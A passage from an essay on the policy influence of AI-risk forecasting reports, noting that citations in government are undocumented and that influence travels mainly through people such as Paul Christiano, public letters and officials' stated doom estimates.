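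Sympathisers and critics both say that this work influences governments, but the influence is hard to document. The forecasting review says that Cotra's and Davidson's models are shaping expectations in government, research and industry. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* adopts the view of Ahmed and her co-authors that the AI safety community's epistemic culture drives much of today's policymaking. Neither supports its claim by naming a law, a hearing or an official paper that cites one of the three reports. Such citations may well exist, but nobody in this debate seems to have counted them, so it is unclear how common they are or whether officials who cite the reports know that the reviews exist.

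The better-documented route into government is through people, though an official who hears a forecast from a colleague has no citation to check. Paul Christiano, who advised Cotra on the biological anchors, founded the Alignment Research Center and later headed safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Transformer. The Forecasting Research Institute, an Open Philanthropy grantee, says it has advised senior American national security officials but cannot share many of the details.

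The texts that politicians are most likely to have seen also contained no forecasts. One was the industry leaders' letter calling for a moratorium on AI development, which Frazier recalls made headlines but did not slow development. Another was the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which Narayanan and Kapoor praised as "admirably blunt", although they strongly disagree with it. Lina Khan, while she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, put the chance of AI doom at 15 per cent and called herself an optimist. Her figure was three times Carlsmith's original estimate, which he had offered as a reason for alarm.
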